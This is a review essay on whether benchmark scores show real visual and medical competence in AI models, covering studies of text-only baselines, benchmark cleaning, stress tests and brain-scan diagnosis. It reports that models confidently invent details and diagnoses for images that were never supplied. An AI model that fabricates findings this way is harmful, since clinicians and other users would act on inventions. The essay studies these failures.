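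Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tested whether models follow the rules they state. They coloured in line drawings of objects to varying degrees, from none of the object to all of it. Models and 173 people stated how much of an object must be red, for example, before they would call it red, and named the colour of the object in each picture. The study compared each model's or person's answers only with their own rule, because no answer is right or wrong in itself.

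GPT-5 mini broke its rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a typical colour, such as apples and strawberries. In one example, it set the threshold at 50% and described the apple as mostly white, but answered "red". Several models named a colour for 15% to 25% of the drawings that had no colour.

People did not follow their stated thresholds very well either. Those who gave a threshold before seeing the pictures said 60% on average but behaved as if it were about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of an area is covered. Some models, including GPT-5, also overestimated coverage, so simply counting broken rules does not compare people and models fairly.

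A better test is to compare different kinds of object, since a model's colour threshold should be the same for an apple and a pentagon. With the amount of colour held equal, GPT-5 followed its rule 25 points less often for objects shown in their typical colours than for plain shapes. The gap was only 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and there was no clear gap for people. Learned associations between objects and colours can thus override the rule a model has just stated, though much less often in some models than in others.

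*PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise bad reasoning. It took 1,044 visual puzzles from an exercise book and used o3 to rewrite the printed solutions as numbered steps. In each solution, o3 then inserted an error at a randomly chosen step and rewrote all later steps to fit. People checked that the location of the first error was clear. The model under test was given the puzzle and the faulty solution and had to find the first wrong step.

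The best model, Skywork-R1V3-38B, found it in 62.3% of cases, and GPT-5 in 52.6%. In a separate test where the models had to solve the puzzles themselves, GPT-5 came first with 37.7%, while Skywork solved 26.9%. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order on both. A model's puzzle score is therefore only a rough guide to how well it can check an explanation.

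When only the final conclusion was wrong, models often marked a correct earlier step as the error. When they solved puzzles themselves, they sometimes stated the correct principle, such as the symmetry of a folded sheet, and then chose an option that contradicted it, so a reader who checked only the explanation would have missed the mistake.

The wording alone gives away some of the errors in PRISM-Bench, which weakens it as a test of visual reasoning. One altered step involves lining up edges "even if their lengths differ slightly", which sounds wrong even without the picture. The benchmark also tests how well models check a solution they are given, so it can't show whether their own explanations reflect how they reached their answers.

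### Objections to the argument

**A model's method can differ from a person's and still be sound if it generalises.** In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "mechanistic chauvinism" to mean the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method is not a human one. They argue that a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people do it differently. A model that has memorised a table of sums cannot, because the table doesn't help with new numbers.

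By this standard, some of the unintended rules in ConceptARC are good. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether empty cells were connected to the edge of the grid, which is how a programmer might well define "outside". Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the ones the test was meant to elicit, but do not call them wrong.

But the unintended rules worked less well overall. By the study's percentages for text input, o3 produced the right grid 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures for Gemini are almost the same. Hard puzzles may cause both unintended rules and wrong grids, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many of the unintended rules were fragile.

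Researchers can also test generality by changing the arbitrary numbers that represent colours. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The model kept most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1, the easier set, so it was not relying on the digits alone. Part of the drop may have occurred because the symbols were harder to process.

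People never saw the version with numbers. If they had been given a table of digits, they might have used digit patterns too, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are questioning other people's claim that the models' high scores on the number version prove humanlike abstraction. This reply holds regardless of how people would have solved that version.

The image version allows a closer comparison because both o3 and the volunteers worked from pictures. About 30% of o3's correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This percentage is based on only about 140 correct grids, and misreading a picture can lead o3 to a rule that looks like a shortcut.

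**The models were from 2025, and developers have since replaced all three.** None of the later studies cited here repeats the hand classification on the models that now solve over 90% of ARC-AGI-2. The closest evidence comes from PotARCin, in which Beger and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on several uses of the same rule. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five additional tests in only 1% to 8% of cases. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results don't show the best they could do.

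The same study tested GPT-5.4 on ten new versions of each of 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. It failed at least one new version for 15 of the 20 puzzles. Like the Qwen model, it could solve one version of a puzzle and fail another.

Newer models can also recognise quite abstract ideas. *ARCANA* (2026) asked models to name the analogy behind puzzles similar to ARC. In two of them, Gemini 3 Pro readily recognised a Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging metal balls, while GPT-5.2 tended to give vaguer descriptions, such as pipes pushing something out at the far end. But Gemini also tended to repeat certain explanations. It used the word "gravity" for 59 of the 200 puzzles, while the human descriptions used it for 7.

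## Can models answer image questions without the image?

Models can often answer image questions without the image. A question about a photograph or a scan may give away its answer in the wording or the answer options, whereas even an unintended rule for a grid puzzle has to come from the grid. To check whether the text gives away the answers, researchers ask the same questions without the images and call the model's score its text-only baseline. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that the developers of VQA, an early benchmark of questions about images, already reported a baseline from the questions alone.

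In the most extensive recent study, *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University reported in March 2026 that leading models kept most of their accuracy without images and also described the missing images in detail. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Unlike an ordinary hallucination, which adds a false detail to a real input, a mirage invents the input itself. An answer based on a mirage can still be correct.

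### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates and circuit diagrams, and sent the questions to the models with no image attached. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all produced mirages over 60% of the time on average.

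Without being shown an image, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi told Live Science that models "could make very rare, very specific things up" (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*).

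Small changes to the prompt made a large difference. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' chat apps reported that the image was missing more often than their APIs did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers stated in the prompt that it had one attachment.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but the model named a disease more often. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompts falsely stated that an image was attached, so the experiment simulates an undetected upload failure. Asadi and colleagues fear that such a failure could lead to wrong clinical decisions, but they did not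 measure how often it happens in practice.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired each question with the right image, a wrong image of the same kind, an unrelated image and a black one. When the image was wrong or black, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt 76% of the time, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. These figures are the paper's mirage rates divided by 0.75, because the paper reports mirages as a share of all pairs, including the quarter with the right image.

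Those percentages are probably too high. The judge checked only for expressions of doubt, so it also counted as a mirage any case where a model confidently described the wrong image in front of it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge of this kind with human labels, and people agreed with only about half of the mirages it flagged.

Capable models can also do much better when asked to check the image. Miah and colleagues had the models answer each question and state whether the image was related to it, unrelated or blank. The share of wrong or black images they accepted fell to 15% for Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. Some weaker models hardly improved, and one accepted every image.

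### The mirage score

A confident description does not have to lead to the right answer, so Asadi and colleagues also measured accuracy. They gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, three medical and three general, with and without the images. For each model and benchmark, they calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. These percentages are relative to the models' accuracy with the images, but NDTV reported that the models "achieved 70-80% accuracy" on the missing images, which would be a much higher result.

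Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right with the images and 60% without them. Its mirage score is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. But random guessing would get 25% right, and those lucky answers inflate the ratio. Subtracting chance from both scores gives

(60 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 0.64

This corrected ratio is easier to interpret. If a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 80% means that it answered 73% of them without guessing, and a score of 60% means that it answered 47% that way. Dividing 47 by 73 gives the same 0.64.

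The correction matters most for yes/no questions, which make up the version of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD that the team used. A model that scored 75% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 0.67, even though it got no useful information from the text. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 43.9% right without images and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score is 0.67, or 0.52 after the correction.

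Asadi and colleagues also state that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added, which would put every mirage score above 0.5. Other numbers in their study don't fit this. When they counted how many questions each model could answer without images, Gemini 3 Pro got 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, compared with 77.8% with images, a score of 0.49. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, its score was 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, so a mirage score depends on how the researchers ask the questions, and a difference in prompts might explain the mismatch.

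How much the image helps also depends heavily on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on ten kinds of material, including X-rays, documents and video. The images raised accuracy by as little as 1.2 percentage points for one kind of material and as much as 77.3 for another.

### Answering as if the image were there, and being told to guess

In the tests so far, nothing in the prompt revealed that the image was missing. For comparison, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions, again without images, but told it that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess.

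The model's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in this comparison. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the note in 23 subjects, better with it in five, and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when it is told the image is missing, but also draws on hidden patterns when it answers as though the image were there. A simpler explanation is that the extra instruction changed how carefully or how long the model reasoned. The comparison covers only one model, and the researchers call their account of the mechanism inferential.

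Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess without the image, then discard the questions it gets right. Whichever explanation of the result is correct, this filter can miss many questions that a model could answer when nobody mentions the missing image. MMMU-Pro's designers first removed questions that text-only models could answer, yet GPT-5.1 still got 48% of the remaining ones right without images, compared with 25% by chance.

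A model's confidence is also an unreliable warning. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that models' confidence matched their accuracy very poorly on text-only inputs, even where accuracy stayed fairly high.

### Where the right answers come from

Part of models' success without the image comes from ordinary knowledge. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer well because most refrigerators are about the same height. In medicine, a patient's history may already make one diagnosis likely, and some diseases are more common than others.

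The wording of a question can also give information away. Asking where a fracture is, for example, implies that there is one. Answer options help when the wrong ones are implausible. Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that offered them, and a bookcase was never closer in the 42 that offered one. A model could get most of these questions right by always choosing the books and never the bookcase. A model can also guess the most common answer. In VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2".

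Some questions may also have leaked into the models' training data, since most benchmarks are public. The improvement when the prompt named the benchmark is consistent with leakage, though it could also mean the model had learned the benchmark's general style.

The habits of question writers are harder to spot by reading the questions. To show how much these habits can reveal about the answers, Asadi and colleagues trained what they call a super-guesser from Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On held-out questions, the super-guesser beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included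 the test questions.

The super-guesser was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test and did not learn to read X-rays. The radiologists had to work from the images. The super-guesser's success proves that a model can top this benchmark without any ability in radiology. The researchers did not give the frontier models that training, so the result does not prove that those models used the same patterns.

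Brown and colleagues developed a way to find such patterns when a benchmark has no training set. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until they have tested every part. The training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7% to 42.7%. It made almost no difference on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions there without the images. General knowledge therefore explains most of GPT-4o's success on MMMU, whereas a model can raise its score on VSI-Bench by learning the question writers' habits.

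### Cleaning a benchmark with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to make comparisons between models depend more on vision:

1. Give every model in the comparison all the questions without the images, and record which ones it answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the removed questions and on the benchmark's training set, and also remove the questions that this model gets right.
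4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

The researchers applied this to three benchmarks and skipped the optional third step. The table gives accuracy with images, in per cent, before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |
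| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions, but not all of those were necessarily flawed, because the models got some right by luck. If three models guessed independently on a perfect benchmark with four options per question, B-Clean would remove 58% of the questions because at least one model would guess the right answer. With five options, it would remove 49%.

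The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because the answer that the text suggests is wrong. A model that ignored the images and always chose that answer would score zero. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. For the same reason, Gemini 3 Pro could hardly have reached 72.8% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, or 52.3% on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, without using the images.

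Asadi and colleagues stress that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both changes were swaps between second and third place, with gaps of one or two points on about 400 to 500 questions, which chance could easily produce. It is more informative that GPT-5.1's eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro shrank. The researchers also warn that cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, because another model might answer different questions from the text alone.

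Brown and colleagues compared their filtering with random removal, a control that B-Clean lacks. Their filters, which target questions with predictable answers, removed 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model they had trained on similar questions, this widened the gap between scores with and without vision from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the increase came from which questions they removed.

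### What removing the image cannot prove

A high text-only baseline is good evidence that a benchmark is a weak test of vision, but not that a model ignores images when it has them. A doctor who reads that a heavy smoker is coughing up blood may suspect lung cancer before opening the scan and still examine it carefully. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that models never use images.

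A low score without the image doesn't prove that a benchmark's questions require it. A model may refuse to answer without an image, and researchers usually count a refusal as wrong, even if the model could have guessed correctly. The questions may also contain patterns that a model could learn. Before it was trained on either benchmark, a text-only model scored close to chance on both MMStar, whose designers chose questions that need the image, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. After Brown and colleagues trained it on some questions from each benchmark and tested it on others, its score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

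Replacing the image is more informative than removing it. Ahmed and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if the image supported the question for 73.9% of black images, but for only 37.5% of wrong images of the same kind and 23.7% of unrelated images. If the model's answers didn't depend on the image, the rate would be the same for all three. The model therefore did use the image, although it often failed to detect that an image showed nothing.

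### What Mirage Probes found inside two models

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from a model's internal vectors whether an answer relied on the image. They used two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers could not directly tell when a model was using an image, so they compared its responses with and without the image. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was missing, and non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer. They also rephrased each question four times and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. This gave them pairs of responses to the same image and almost the same question.

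They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the internal vectors. Across three benchmarks, a basic probe was right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses was right 65% and 52% of the time. The internal vectors therefore held some information about the label that the wording did not, though the advantage was modest.

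Another probe used the difference between the vectors with and without the image, and reached 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen. But the labels depend on how the model responds without the image, so the probe may have partly detected the model's uncertainty when the image was missing.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this distinction mainly on differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues. For Ovis, the text of these questions made the correct answer less likely on average, while the text of the other two benchmarks made it more likely.

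If they are right, removing textual clues from benchmarks and training data would not stop the second kind. But they present the two kinds as a hypothesis. The labels rest on rules of thumb, and a model may give the same answer with and without an image because the image confirmed what the text suggested. The results also show only correlations. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the internal vectors and see whether the mirages change too.

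### When training raises accuracy but not the use of images

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to look at an image if the text is enough. Developers usually train a model to assign a high probability to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues show that ignoring the image costs a model, at best,

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here A is the answer, Q is the question and V is the image. H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. For a yes/no question that the image settles completely, the image adds one bit if the text gives no clue. If the text already makes the right answer 90% likely, the image adds only 0.47 bits, so the training signal to use it is about half as strong.

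In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) looked for this effect in medicine by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained on medical text, and one trained on medical images with text. Both kinds of training used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. They tested each version on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks, giving it each question with the right image, a grey image and a randomly chosen wrong image.

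Training on images and text raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when the model received a wrong image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The accuracy gain is only nine questions and could be due to chance, which is less likely for the 34-question drop in changed answers.

The effect was clearest on PMC-VQA, the benchmark whose training questions the developers had used. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, and from 29% to 48% with a grey one. If a grey image counts as no image, the mirage score rose from 0.58 to 0.84. This suggests the model had mostly learned to answer the benchmark's questions from their text, though the result comes from only 100 questions.

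Other measurements are less alarming. Replacing the image with a grey one lowered the model's average score across all four benchmarks by 13.0 points before training and 12.5 after it. An answer can also stay the same for good reasons when the image changes, since "Is the liver normal?" has the same answer for any two healthy patients. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* reports how two versions of the model answered that question when given a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal scan. The version trained on images pointed out the mismatch and declined to judge. The version trained only on text also noted that a chest X-ray was unsuitable, but then described a normal liver.

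Results from other training methods support the same conclusion. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions in the style of VSI-Bench, its accuracy rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary questions with their correct images. Its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate on black and wrong images also rose, from 44.7% to 96.4%, probably because every training example had rewarded it for answering.

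Developers can reduce this problem by adding black and wrong images to the training data and teaching the model to decline to answer when it gets one. Ahmed and colleagues combined this with an additional training stage and cut mirage rates in ten models from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models also became more likely to decline when the image was right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined for 14.8% of valid images on average, up from 2.6%, and another model declined for 44.3% in one training run. Wrong images of the same kind as the right one remained the hardest to catch. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered as if 24.4% of them were right. This is the kind of error to expect if a hospital's software mixes up two patients' X-rays.

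## Do medical benchmark scores show that a model can diagnose?

Language models now do very well on written medical exams. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best score was 94.8%.

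That score would be good evidence of wide medical knowledge in a human candidate. It is harder to interpret for a model, because the questions that were hard for people were only partly the ones that were hard for models. The correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that both groups had the same order of difficulty. The models also did worse on questions with images. Their odds of answering correctly were about a third of those on other questions, so a model that got 95% of the other questions right would get about 86% of the image questions right. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón caution against reading the scores as evidence of competence equivalent to a human's, and add that the scores do not establish how a model would perform in a clinic.

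### Six stress tests from Microsoft Research

In a stress test, researchers alter a model's input to see whether its answers change as they should. Gu, Fu and colleagues ran six such tests on leading models in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). Most of the questions came from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question combines a short text about a patient with one or more images, such as X-rays or photographs of skin, and offers several possible answers.

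The researchers first removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions. They then did the same with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with images before the arrow and without them after it.

| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
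| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

The JAMA scores are weak evidence of how well a model interprets images, since GPT-5 lost less than 4 points without them. Models with similar scores can also differ in how much their scores depend on the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored almost the same with images, but Gemini lost 9.9 points without them and o3 lost 2.1.

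On the 175 questions that need the image, random guessing would get 35 (20%) right. GPT-5 got 66 right without the images, far too many to be luck. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models used patterns in the questions, or remembered some of them, because many are available online.

Images raised GPT-5's accuracy by 28.6 points on these questions, compared with 13.3 points on NEJM as a whole, and its mirage score was 0.57 on these questions, compared with 0.84 overall. GPT-5 therefore relied on the images more where they were needed. But even with the images it answered only 66.3% of these questions correctly, so its overall NEJM score overstates its accuracy on questions that require the image.

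GPT-4o scored far below chance without the images because it often refused to answer. On JAMA, where the text is usually enough, it lost only one point, so it cannot have refused often there. A doctor would want an assistant to behave roughly this way, but refusing lowers its accuracy score. Gu and colleagues also say that refusing may be the more appropriate response.

#### Changing the answer options

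In the third test, Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options of the 175 questions. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 4.0 points and o3's by 6.3 points, while o4-mini's stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the models had learned something about the position of the answers. With images, however, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they attribute partly to chance. Chance could also explain much of the drops without images, since those amount to between 7 and 11 questions and the rise to 8.

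The paper's abstract states that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes". These accuracy figures only weakly support that claim, because four of the five models scored slightly higher after the shuffle when given images. But average accuracy can stay stable even if many individual answers change, so testing the claim requires counting the changed answers.

The fourth test gives stronger evidence of a shortcut. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from unrelated questions. The figures are GPT-5's accuracy in per cent.

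| Wrong options replaced | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| One | 33.1 | 69.7 |
| Two | 29.2 | 73.7 |
| Three | 24.3 | 86.3 |
| All four | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Without the image, GPT-5's advantage over chance disappeared once all of the original wrong options were replaced with unrelated ones. The original set of options must therefore have helped it find the right answer. Question writers may start from the right answer and add diseases that resemble it, which would make the right answer the one with the most in common with the rest. A model might also recognise the whole set from its training data. A preference for common diseases explains less, because it should also have helped when the wrong options were unrelated.

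Accuracy with the image rose because the wrong answers became easier to rule out. GPT-5 got 90.9% of these easier questions right with the image and 20.0% without it. This 71-point gap is very good evidence that the model can get useful medical information from images, at least when it only has to tell the right disease from unrelated ones. Diagnosing real patients tends to be harder because it requires telling similar diseases apart.

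The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". When the image was withheld, this change raised GPT-5's accuracy by about 5 points and Gemini's and o4-mini's by about 9. A model that guesses at random but never picks "Unknown" would gain 5 points, because it chooses among four options instead of five. The models apparently ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer instead of choosing it to indicate that the image was missing.

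#### Swapping the image

For the fifth test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions whose answers depend closely on visual features. They replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5% and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

Gu and colleagues read the drops as a sign that the models depend on remembered pairings of images and answers. They acknowledge that the new images may be harder or more ambiguous than the originals. This caveat is important because journals choose images that show a condition clearly, and a substitute may not. Testing doctors on the swapped questions would show how much harder the questions had become.

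The result also shows that GPT-5 responded to at least some of the new images. If it had kept all its original answers, it could have been right on at most the 16.7% of questions it had previously got wrong. It scored 51.7%, so it changed its answer to the one the new image supported on at least 35% of questions.

#### Asking for the reasoning

In the last test, Gu and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions. This lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. They also read explanations by hand and found that some models described features that were not in the image but still chose the right answer. Others misread the image at the start, and their later reasoning reinforced the mistake. The paper's examples show that these failures happen, but not how often.

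#### Reading the combined result

Gu and colleagues combine the first five tests into a robustness score, the average of 1 minus a measure of fragility for each test. The separate results are more useful than this average, which is hard to interpret. In the first test, a model counts as fragile if its accuracy drops without the image. In the second, it counts as fragile if its accuracy stays above chance. If a model depends on the image, its accuracy should drop in both tests, which would lower its score in the first and raise it in the second.

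For the study, three board-certified clinicians scored each benchmark on ten features, such as how many steps of reasoning its questions need and whether a person could answer them without the image. They rated NEJM high on both reasoning and vision, and JAMA high on reasoning but mostly solvable from text. They rated VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA as dependent on the image but needing little inference, and OmniMedVQA as low on both reasoning and vision.

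GPT-5 scored 87.4% on OmniMedVQA and 86.6% on JAMA, the two benchmarks that depend least on close inspection of the image, but only 67.9% on VQA-RAD and 58.9% on PMC-VQA. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this is only a rough pattern, but it is a good reason not to average them into one "medical" score. Gu and colleagues conclude that such scores do not directly reflect readiness for practice. They also report that newer models still do better than older ones under the stricter conditions, and they accept this as a real but modest gain in ability.

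### Does the diagnosis survive a change of presentation?

A model may already have seen question sets that come from journals. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans from hospital patients instead. An MRI scan of the brain is a stack of images called slices, usually about 20 in this study. Half of the 90 patients had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a cancer that had spread there from another organ. The two can look very similar on a scan. Laboratory examination of the tumour had confirmed each patient's diagnosis.

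The models had to choose between the two tumours or answer "UNSURE". Khoramfar and colleagues then made changes that should not affect the diagnosis. They reversed or shuffled the slices, moved those showing the tumour to the start or end, reworded the instructions, and changed which tumour the instructions named first. Finally, they removed every slice in which neuroradiologists had marked tumour or swelling, which left "UNSURE" as the only sensible answer.

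The study used T1 scans with a contrast agent, which show the active parts of the tumour, and T2 scans, which show swelling well. The table gives percentages of patients, with T1 before the slash and T2 after it.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Changed with reversed slices | Changed with tumour names swapped | Diagnosed without the tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 63.3 | 11.1 / 21.1 | 6.7 / 11.1 | 58.9 / 22.2 |
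| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 / 52.2 | 5.6 / 14.4 | 5.6 / 11.1 | 26.7 / 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 / 45.6 | 7.8 / 16.7 | 14.4 / 16.7 | 31.1 / 1.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.6 / 47.8 | 23.9 / 48.9 | 59.1 / 67.8 | 76.1 / 27.8 |

The paper's most striking figures all come from MedGemma, a model that Google trained for medicine. It changed its diagnosis for 67.8% of patients on T2 scans when the instructions named the tumours in the opposite order. The general models were much steadier, but they still changed their answers too often for a diagnosis that leads to surgery. Even GPT-5.4 gave a different answer for about one patient in 18 when it received the T1 slices in reverse order. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, although the researchers chose model settings to minimise it.

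When a change in the slices of T2 scans led GPT-5.4 to change its diagnosis, the new diagnosis corrected a wrong one 83% of the time. Average accuracy would therefore not reveal this instability and could even improve. The instability still matters because a doctor who gets one answer cannot tell whether a different slice order would have produced another.

The tumour location that GPT-5.4 reported was also unstable. When the order of the slices was reversed, the reported location switched from one side of the brain to the other in up to 20.5% of T2 cases. Reversing the order does not mirror the individual images, so left and right stay the same in each of them.

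Accuracy did not predict how often a model would still name a tumour after the tumour slices were removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model on T1 scans, but it named a tumour for 58.9% of patients when no marked tumour remained visible. GPT-5.4 was less accurate and also less likely to do this. All models abstained more on T2 scans. The task may have encouraged guessing, since asking about two tumours implies that the patient has one of them, although the instructions offered "UNSURE" as an answer.

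For comparison, older statistical methods trained on measurements from the scans got 71% to 77% right on T1 and 78% to 79% on T2, so the T2 scans held more usable information than the VLMs extracted from them. The older methods had an advantage because they were trained on examples from the same task and experts outlined each tumour for them.

The study has only 90 patients, so the margin of error for most of its accuracy figures is about 10 points either way. It also covers just one difficult choice between two diseases. It is good evidence that accuracy and stability are different things, but its percentages can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of scan.

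### Does medical training help?

MedGemma's results suggest that training on medical material does not by itself make a model reliable at diagnosis. The fairest comparison in the brain study is with Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model of similar size. MedGemma was about 2 to 4 points more accurate, a difference well within the margin of error, and it changed its answers far more often. The models also differ in other ways, so medical training may not have caused the instability.

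LLaVA-Med, an older and smaller medical model, shows how a benchmark can hide a complete failure. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested whether models and radiologists could tell if a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, which was present in 100 of the 200 cases. LLaVA-Med answered 197 of the questions, every time with "Yes". A model that does this can get at most half of a balanced set right, but it would have scored about 90% if 90% of the X-rays had shown the finding. The radiologists were more accurate than every system on these 200 cases, though two of them gave the same answer in only 81% of cases.

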